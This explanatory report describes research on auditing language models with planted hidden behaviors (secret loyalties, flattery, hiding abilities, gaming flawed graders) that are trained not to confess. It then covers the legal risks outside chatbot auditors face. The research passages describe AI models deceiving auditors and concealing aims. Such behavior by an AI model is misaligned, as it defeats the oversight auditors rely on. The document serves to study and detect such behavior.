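Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a search once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to disclose it. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

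| What the agent could do | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat normally and set the system prompt | 35.5 |
| Also have the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0 |
| Also have the model write the user's messages | 53.2 |
| Also choose the first words of the model's reply | 51.6 |
| Also steer the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3 |

A second model helped the agent with the three middle methods by generating many varied inputs. The last method requires access to the model's internals, and it made the agent perform worse because steering often produced false confessions of misbehavior.

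Sheshadri and colleagues class the three middle methods as "black-box" because none involves looking inside the model. But ordinary chat products don't offer these methods, so the best estimate for someone limited to conversation is 35.5 percent, and even that figure applies only if they control the system prompt.

Whether internal access helped depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior and how they had trained the models not to confess it. Some models had learned the behavior from documents describing it, others from example conversations. When the training against confessing was the weaker of two kinds, internal tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models trained on documents and made almost no difference on the others. When it was the stronger kind, the tools lowered average success by three to four percentage points on both groups.

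This seems to conflict with Anthropic's exercise, in which the teams with internal access won. But those teams also had the training data, and people may follow up a faint clue better than a small model does. When the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tasks, one tool pointed to features of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A stronger investigator might benefit more from the same tools.

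With access to training, researchers have since developed a better internal method. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviors to train a small add-on. When attached to another model of the same family, it makes that model describe its own behavior. With the add-on, the agent's success rate rose to 59 percent. The paper puts the next-best method at 53 percent, but the 58 percent reported in *AuditBench* would reduce the lead to one point. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) also trained such an add-on on blends of models, which raised the rate at which it named the planted behaviors by 4.7 percentage points.

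Shenoy and colleagues' add-on brought out 16 of 52 behaviors in a copy of the model from Anthropic's exercise, compared with two without the add-on. The model never stated the objective behind these behaviors, which was to score well with the flawed grading programs.

The add-on also often reports behaviors that a model doesn't have. In one test for models that hide their abilities, it flagged 33 percent of responses from models that did and 16 percent from models that didn't. If 5 percent of models hid their abilities, only about one flag in ten would be correct. The *AuditBench* success rates have a related weakness, because an agent can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong.

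### What planted aims leave out

A chatbot may acquire a hidden aim by accident. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on users' approval learned to target the people who were easiest to manipulate. Nobody had written that goal down, so a detector that looks for the effects of an instruction might miss it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberate, narrow training may also leave clearer traces inside a model than behavior that develops gradually.

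Planting a hidden aim can also damage a model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined one published set of models whose written reasoning scored only 47 percent for naturalness. A score of 100 percent means that a judge can't tell the reasoning from the original model's. On their own medical models, all three internal tools helped an investigator find a planted racial bias, but one made an age bias harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the training method strongly affects what internal tools can find.

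Auditors who can only ask a chatbot questions can miss behaviors that have rare triggers. An auditor needs about 3,000 random queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing a behavior that one query in 1,000 triggers, according to a formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026). A trigger that is rare in a test can still come up constantly for some users. Srivastava compares this to a self-driving car that was tested little in snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

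Some *AuditBench* models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When it had the models write the user's messages, they invented users from Anthropic, and the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted in a model a loyalty to one politician that only certain users triggered. Outside tests found nothing unless the auditor already knew whom the model favored.

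Someone who can retrain the model may not need to guess the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes bringing out hidden behaviors by training a model briefly on a small, fixed set of examples. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and outside auditors of commercial chatbots rarely have the access it requires.

An auditor's wording can also suppress the behavior being tested. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that were instructed to recommend sponsored products. Adding a short user request for a table removed the bias in all 12, except for harmful products. Auditors like tables because they are easy to grade, but asking for one could make a biased assistant look honest.

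A company that recognizes an auditor could deliberately change its chatbot's answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few answers it would have to change in a test that compares two groups of 200 queries each. Each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a percentage point, so the company could hide one point of disparity by changing two of the 400 answers, or ten points by changing 20. Conversations donated by real customers are harder to rig because no auditor was involved when the chatbot replied.

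Even a perfect test of this kind would detect only a chatbot's aim. A person's purpose is a later step on the scale from pattern to intent. In Jiang and colleagues' test, the plainly stated goal was only to get the customer to choose an option. It didn't mention distress or debt, but 12 of the 15 models used them anyway. An airline manager who wrote such an instruction might have wanted only to save money on refunds and be appalled by the replies. Another might have read the replies for months and left the instruction in place. The customers' conversations would look the same in both cases.

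## Lawsuits, account bans and rights of access

Companies can sue people who publish outside audits. In July 2023, more than two years before the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted Grok's sexualized images, X Corp., which runs X, sued the Center over its reports on hateful posts. The case shows which legal arguments a company can use against critics who study its product without permission, and where those arguments fail.

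### X's case against the Center

When the Center joined Twitter (now X) in 2019, it accepted terms that prohibited scraping without the company's consent. For a February 2023 report, it used SNScrape, a program that works through Twitter's search function, to collect 9,615 public posts from ten accounts that Musk had reinstated. The Center estimated that these accounts would bring in up to $19 million a year in advertising. X also alleged that the Center had used a Dutch foundation's password to get X's data from Brandwatch, a company that analyzes social media.

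X claimed that the scraping broke its contract with the Center, and that using a borrowed password violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law. It also accused the Center of interfering with X's contract with Brandwatch and of inducing Brandwatch to break it. X didn't sue for defamation, which would have required arguing that the reports were false, but it sought at least tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost because of the reports.

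Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) mostly concerns which losses count. In California, someone who breaks a contract owes only for losses that both sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. Breyer found that in 2019 the Center couldn't have foreseen that Musk would buy Twitter and restore banned accounts, or that a report about those accounts would drive advertisers away.

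His second reason was constitutional. He relied on the supermarket chain Food Lion's lawsuit against the television network ABC over an undercover investigation. An appeals court ruled that Food Lion couldn't recover lost sales without meeting the stricter standards for defamation. Like those lost sales, X's losses came from other people's reactions to a publication. X's lawyers conceded that it had not claimed any losses that it would have suffered if the Center had scraped the posts but published nothing.

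Companies can still recover costs that an investigator's methods directly cause. Breyer contrasted X's case with one in which activists secretly filmed Planned Parenthood's staff. Planned Parenthood recovered some of its security costs because it would probably have incurred them even if the activists had never released the videos. X offered to amend its complaint to add similar costs, such as staff time and new defenses against scraping. Breyer refused because the Center had only collected public posts and had explained in its report how it did so.

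The CFAA claim failed because a civil suit like X's requires at least $5,000 in losses from technical harm, such as damaged data, and X had shown no such losses. Breyer struck the other claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets courts quickly end lawsuits that target speech on public issues. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

The ruling protects auditors less than it may seem to. Breyer didn't decide whether X's ban on scraping was valid or whether the borrowed password made the access unauthorized. Someone who opens an X account in 2026 can also foresee much more than the Center could in 2019, though the constitutional argument would still apply.

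Chatbots also differ from public posts because the company has to compute every answer. If each answer costs the company a cent, 5,000 questions cost it $50. Even if a court counted computing costs as technical harm, an auditor would have to ask 500,000 questions to reach $5,000.

X appealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting the Center. Nayar, writing for the EFF, explains that X's reading of the CFAA would also outlaw sharing a password with family. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeals judges seemed skeptical of X at a hearing, which probably took place on September 30, 2026. One questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the Center could be liable for publishing true information. The court appears not to have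 ruled by early December.

Another California judge dismissed X's suit against Bright Data, an Israeli company accused of collecting and selling public posts, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. Law360's *X Corp.'s Data Scraping Suit Stymied By Copyright Act* attributes the dismissal to federal copyright law. Users generally own the copyright in their posts, so X couldn't use its own terms to claim similar control over copying. It is less clear how this applies to a chatbot's answers, which may have no copyright owner.

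### The suits against Media Matters

In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, for reporting that ads for major brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. X alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, then kept refreshing the feed until the ads and posts appeared together.

This was in effect a simulated-user audit with a very unusual user, so its screenshots couldn't show how often ordinary users saw such pairings. To avoid this objection, an auditor should describe the account and the number of attempts next to the finding, not in an appendix.

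X filed this suit in Texas, where it has gone much better for the company. Fortune (2024) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss it, reasoning that Media Matters had targeted companies based in his district, including AT&T, and so could expect a lawsuit there. Texas has its own anti-SLAPP law, but a 2019 appeals ruling, *Klocke v. Watson*, prevents federal courts in the state from applying it. Media Matters therefore lacked the means of early dismissal that had helped the Center.

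In July 2025 an appeals court told the Texas court to reconsider whether to move X's case against Media Matters to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Corp. Will Again Face Media Matters’ Texas to California Bid* (2025). The case was still in Texas in April 2026. Brewer (2026), in *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, reports that Media Matters had to hand over information about its editorial process as well as the employee lists.

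X has also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked the foreign cases, but Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that an appeals court reversed the order in December 2025. X's terms specified where disputes had to go to court, but according to MLex's *X Corp. gets US injunction barring foreign suits against Media Matters reversed* (2025), Media Matters had given up its right to rely on this clause by fighting the Irish case for over a year without mentioning it. By then the group said it had spent millions of dollars.

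Government agencies also demanded Media Matters' records. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, courts blocked demands from the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri, and then one from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC appealed but announced a settlement in May 2026. Media Matters called the settlement a historic victory, though it doesn't end X's own lawsuits.

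Fear of a lawsuit can lead auditors to change their plans even if no one sues them. Breyer's order cites a survey of 167 academics and researchers, which found that more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, stalled or canceled. Over half the people interviewed said they feared X would sue them.

### Which risks are criminal

Breaking a website's rules is usually a matter of contract, but some audits can lead to prosecution:

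| What the auditor does | Main kind of risk |
|---|---|
| Uses a script or a fake account against the terms | Contractual |
| Returns after the company has blocked access | Contractual, possibly criminal |
| Publishes a false and damaging claim about the company | Civil suit for defamation |
| Mishandles donated chats | Fines and civil claims, mainly under privacy law |
| Makes or keeps sexual abuse images of children | Criminal |
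| Loses an account or a visa | Practical |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had searched a license-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded authorized access, because he was allowed into the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either can or can't access a system. It didn't decide whether only technical barriers can limit access for this test, or whether written rules can too.

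In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper described the five basic audit designs, and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some of them planned to test job sites for discrimination using fake profiles. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms in this way wouldn't violate the act, so the researchers had nothing left to challenge. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely for breaking terms of service, but it can withdraw that policy at any time.

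An auditor who keeps accessing a service after being blocked takes a bigger legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that Power Ventures had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by continuing to access Facebook after a warning letter and technical blocks. A banned auditor who opens another account under a new name is in a similar position.

A contract claim can be expensive even without a criminal case. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking. hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

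### What the chatbots' terms prohibit

OpenAI's terms of January 2025 forbade ChatGPT users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's consumer terms of the same year prohibited using Claude through "automated or non-human means" unless the user had an API key or other permission. Google's general terms of May 2024, which also cover Gemini, banned "fake accounts" and automated access that ignores the "machine-readable instructions" on its pages. Companies revise their terms often, so auditors should save the version in force on the day of each test.

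Using an API is therefore legally safer than running a script in the chat product, because companies sell APIs for automated use. But the comparisons of the two routes showed that the API can give misleading results about what ordinary users see. Typing questions by hand, as Harvey and colleagues did with Rufus, avoids the ban on automation but produces a smaller sample. The invented people that Jarin and colleagues used to test chatbots' memories could break rules against fake accounts even if someone typed every message.

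None of these three sets of terms contained a general ban on publishing test results. Some business software contracts do contain such bans, called DeWitt clauses after a computer scientist whose published tests annoyed the database company Oracle. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments, but it doesn't give them a right to collect the evidence with a script.

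X's terms of November 2024 went further than these by setting a price for scraping. Anyone who accessed more than a million posts in a day would owe $15,000 per million. An agreed price could spare X from having to show a foreseeable loss, which it couldn't do in the Center's case. Most audits would stay well below the limit. Fontana and colleagues, for example, collected about 54,000 of Grok's public conversations a day, though each conversation contains several posts.

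### Losing an account, or a visa

A company can ban an auditor without going to court. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen was testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from films. The company suspended his account, and suspended him again when he opened new accounts to continue testing. He and the scientist Gary Marcus still published the results.

A ban can also skew an audit's statistics. If a company suspends accounts that ask about suicide or weapons, the auditor loses the hardest questions first, and the remaining answers make the product look safer. If a chatbot fails on 20 of 100 sensitive questions and 10 of 400 ordinary ones, its total failure rate is 6 percent. If a ban then prevents the auditor from asking half the sensitive questions, the expected rate falls to 20 failures out of 450, or 4.4 percent. Auditors can prevent this distortion by asking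 the questions in random order, and they can keep the answers already collected by saving each one outside the account.

Foreign researchers may also lose access to the United States. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of pressuring American platforms to censor speech. One was Imran Ahmed, the Center's chief executive and a permanent resident of the United States. He sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

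The other targets included the heads of the German group HateAid and the former European commissioner Thierry Breton. That same month, Reuters reported that consular staff had been ordered to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation. A fact-checker who grades a chatbot's political answers has reason to worry about such a rule, even though auditing a chatbot isn't censorship.

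### Defamation and donated chats

A company can sue an auditor for defamation for publishing a false statement that harms its reputation. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure has to prove that the auditor knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. In England, the company must first show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss. The auditor then generally has to prove that the statement is true or rely on another defense.

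The wording of a claim matters a lot in a lawsuit. Auditors can easily prove "Grok gave this answer in 7 of 70 runs" with records, but repeated runs can't establish a claim about intent, such as "xAI built Grok to deceive voters". The European Union's anti-SLAPP directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026, gives some protection against abusive suits with a cross-border element. It lets courts dismiss unfounded cases early and lets people in the EU seek compensation at home for abusive suits brought against them elsewhere.

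Researchers who collect donated chats also risk breaking data protection law. European law gives extra protection to information about health, religion and politics, and ChatGPT had saved health details about many of the users in Dash and colleagues' study. Donors can agree to share such information about themselves, but not about other people they mentioned, such as a friend going through a divorce. Researchers need a legal basis for using those people's information too, and should remove names before anyone reads the files. Exemptions for journalism vary widely between countries.

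The order against Media Matters shows why auditors shouldn't promise donors absolute secrecy. A court might make an auditor hand over files, and donors' names are only sure to stay secret if the auditor hasn't kept them.

### Images that auditors may not make

Good intentions are not a general defense for making sexual abuse images of children. Under British law, generating one with an AI tool counts as the crime of making it. American federal law also bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. It offers a defense to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy or report them, but not to someone who sets out to make one as a test.

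A scraper can also save illegal images by accident. An auditor who downloads 20,000 pictures from Grok's public replies doesn't know what they contain until a person or program has checked them. The safest approach is to take legal advice before collecting anything, keep links instead of files where possible, and agree on a reporting procedure with a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material. They could test safeguards before a product's release, but the amendment would not protect a reporter who tried the same prompts without approval.

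### Promises not to sue

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies make a legal promise not to sue people who test AI systems in good faith and follow reasonable rules on disclosing what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts. They also suggested letting universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, because companies might approve only friendly researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

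Companies have mostly adopted the legal promise, and only for some kinds of research. Several large developers already had such a promise for people who report security holes, and OpenAI broadened its version to include some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard promise covering AI testing that companies can adopt. Auditors have reason to read the details, because a promise about security may cover a prompt that exposes other users' data but not a study of flattery or political slant.

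American copyright law bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, and every three years the Librarian of Congress decides on exemptions. In October 2024 the Librarian renewed an exemption for good-faith security research but refused one for research on bias and other harms in generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that the main obstacles for these researchers were companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption from this law wouldn't change. By that reasoning, the second of Longpre and colleagues' promises looks more useful than another exemption.

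### What Article 40 gives researchers

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data, so they don't have to rely on a company's promise. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health.

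The article provides two kinds of access. Under paragraph 12, qualified researchers, including those at nonprofit groups rather than universities, can get data that is already public on the service. Under paragraph 4, vetted researchers can request internal data. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply through a national regulator, usually in the country where the company has its European base. The company then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

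At the start of 2026, the Commission hadn't designated any stand-alone chatbot. It was assessing ChatGPT's search feature, for which OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well over the threshold. A company has four months to comply after designation, so auditors should check the Commission's published list before planning a study around Article 40. Some chatbots do run inside designated services, such as Grok on X, which the Commission designated in 2023.

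The right to public data would help little with ChatGPT even after designation, because its conversations are private. Internal data would be much more valuable. A random sample of real questions, with personal details removed, would give auditors the sampling frame they lack. They could use a log of refusals by date to check whether a drop like the one in Copilot's election refusals followed a change in the filter.

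Experience with social media suggests that such access may work poorly. For *TikTok's Research API: Problems Without Explanations* (2025), Entrena-Serrano and colleagues collected donated records of the videos people had seen, then looked up each video through TikTok's interface for researchers. The interface returned no information for one in eight videos. The missing videos included advertisements and posts from particular accounts, with no apparent reason for the gaps.

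If the missing eighth were random, researchers could still estimate percentages correctly, but a study of advertising would be badly wrong if ads were missing more often than other videos. Researchers who used only the interface couldn't have found the problem, because they would have had no independent list of videos to check its results against. Scraping and data donations therefore remain necessary even when researchers have a right to official data.

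In October 2025 the Commission also found, in a preliminary decision, that TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made it too hard for researchers to get public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. In December it fined X €120 million for several violations, including obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms that prohibited scraping. X had used the same kind of clause to sue the Center in California.

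### Records that testing cannot reach

Courts and regulators can demand a company's internal messages, which might show what staff expected when they edited a system prompt. In an American lawsuit, each side can usually require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. The Center argued that X had avoided suing for defamation partly because it didn't want discovery about the content on its platform. Media Matters found that discovery can be just as hard on auditors.

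A copyright case has produced the kind of sample that auditors want. *The New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. In a random sample of that size, a type of answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 200 times. But the publishers received the conversations under confidentiality rules so that they could look for copied articles, and they can't simply use them to audit ChatGPT's answers on elections.

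Regulators can demand information from companies without filing a lawsuit. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require documents, inspect offices and order access to a service's databases and algorithms. From August 2026, it can also enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models, by demanding their technical documentation and evaluating the models itself. These powers apply whether or not the chatbot built on a model counts as a very large platform. In Britain, Ofcom can demand information from services covered by the Online Safety Act, and ignoring a demand can be a crime.

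In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and measure harm to children. Prosecutors can go further and have a company's offices searched. In February 2026 French police searched X's Paris offices as part of a criminal investigation that had grown to include Grok.

These powers depend on officials choosing to use them, and much of what officials collect stays secret. An audit can help officials make specific requests. A regulator who knows that a chatbot's answers shifted on July 6 can ask for the messages about the prompt edited that day, whereas a request for everything about political bias invites delay.

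### One chat product, two auditors

Suppose a reporter in Los Angeles and an academic in Rotterdam each want to ask the same stand-alone chatbot 5,000 questions about voting. Both open paid accounts in their own names and break the company's terms by running a script in the chat product. The European Commission has not designated the product under the Digital Services Act.

| Risk or right | Reporter in Los Angeles | Academic in Rotterdam |
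|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Low unless the reporter continues after a block | Low with a real name and no bypassed security |
| Breach of contract | Real, but losses may be small | Real, and possibly subject to another country's law |
| Account ban | Likely if the company detects the script | The same |
| Suit over the published results | Strong free-speech protection, except perhaps outside California | Weaker speech protection, but help from the anti-SLAPP directive |
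| Visa trouble | None for a US citizen | Possible |
| Access to internal data | None by right | None until the Commission designates the product |

A reporter's main worry is where the company sues. In California, the reporter could use the anti-SLAPP law to have a weak case dismissed early and make the company pay the legal fees. In a Texas federal court, the same reporter might spend years handing over notes and emails. Reporters should claim no more than the data support, and ask a lawyer which court the chatbot's terms specify.

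The academic has to be more careful about identity. Dutch criminal law lists using a false identity as one way of breaking into a computer, so invented accounts could carry more risk than they would in the United States after *Sandvig v. Barr*. European copyright law also lets universities mine works they can lawfully access, even if a contract forbids it. But a 2015 ruling by the EU's top court suggests that this right doesn't cover chatbot answers without copyright or database protection, so the company's terms would apply to them.

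Both could reduce their exposure by running most of the 5,000 questions through the API and typing a random 300 into the chat product by hand, which avoids using a script where the terms forbid it. At two minutes each, the 300 questions would take ten hours. If 10 percent of those answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for all 5,000. A margin of 3.4 points is precise enough for many stories.
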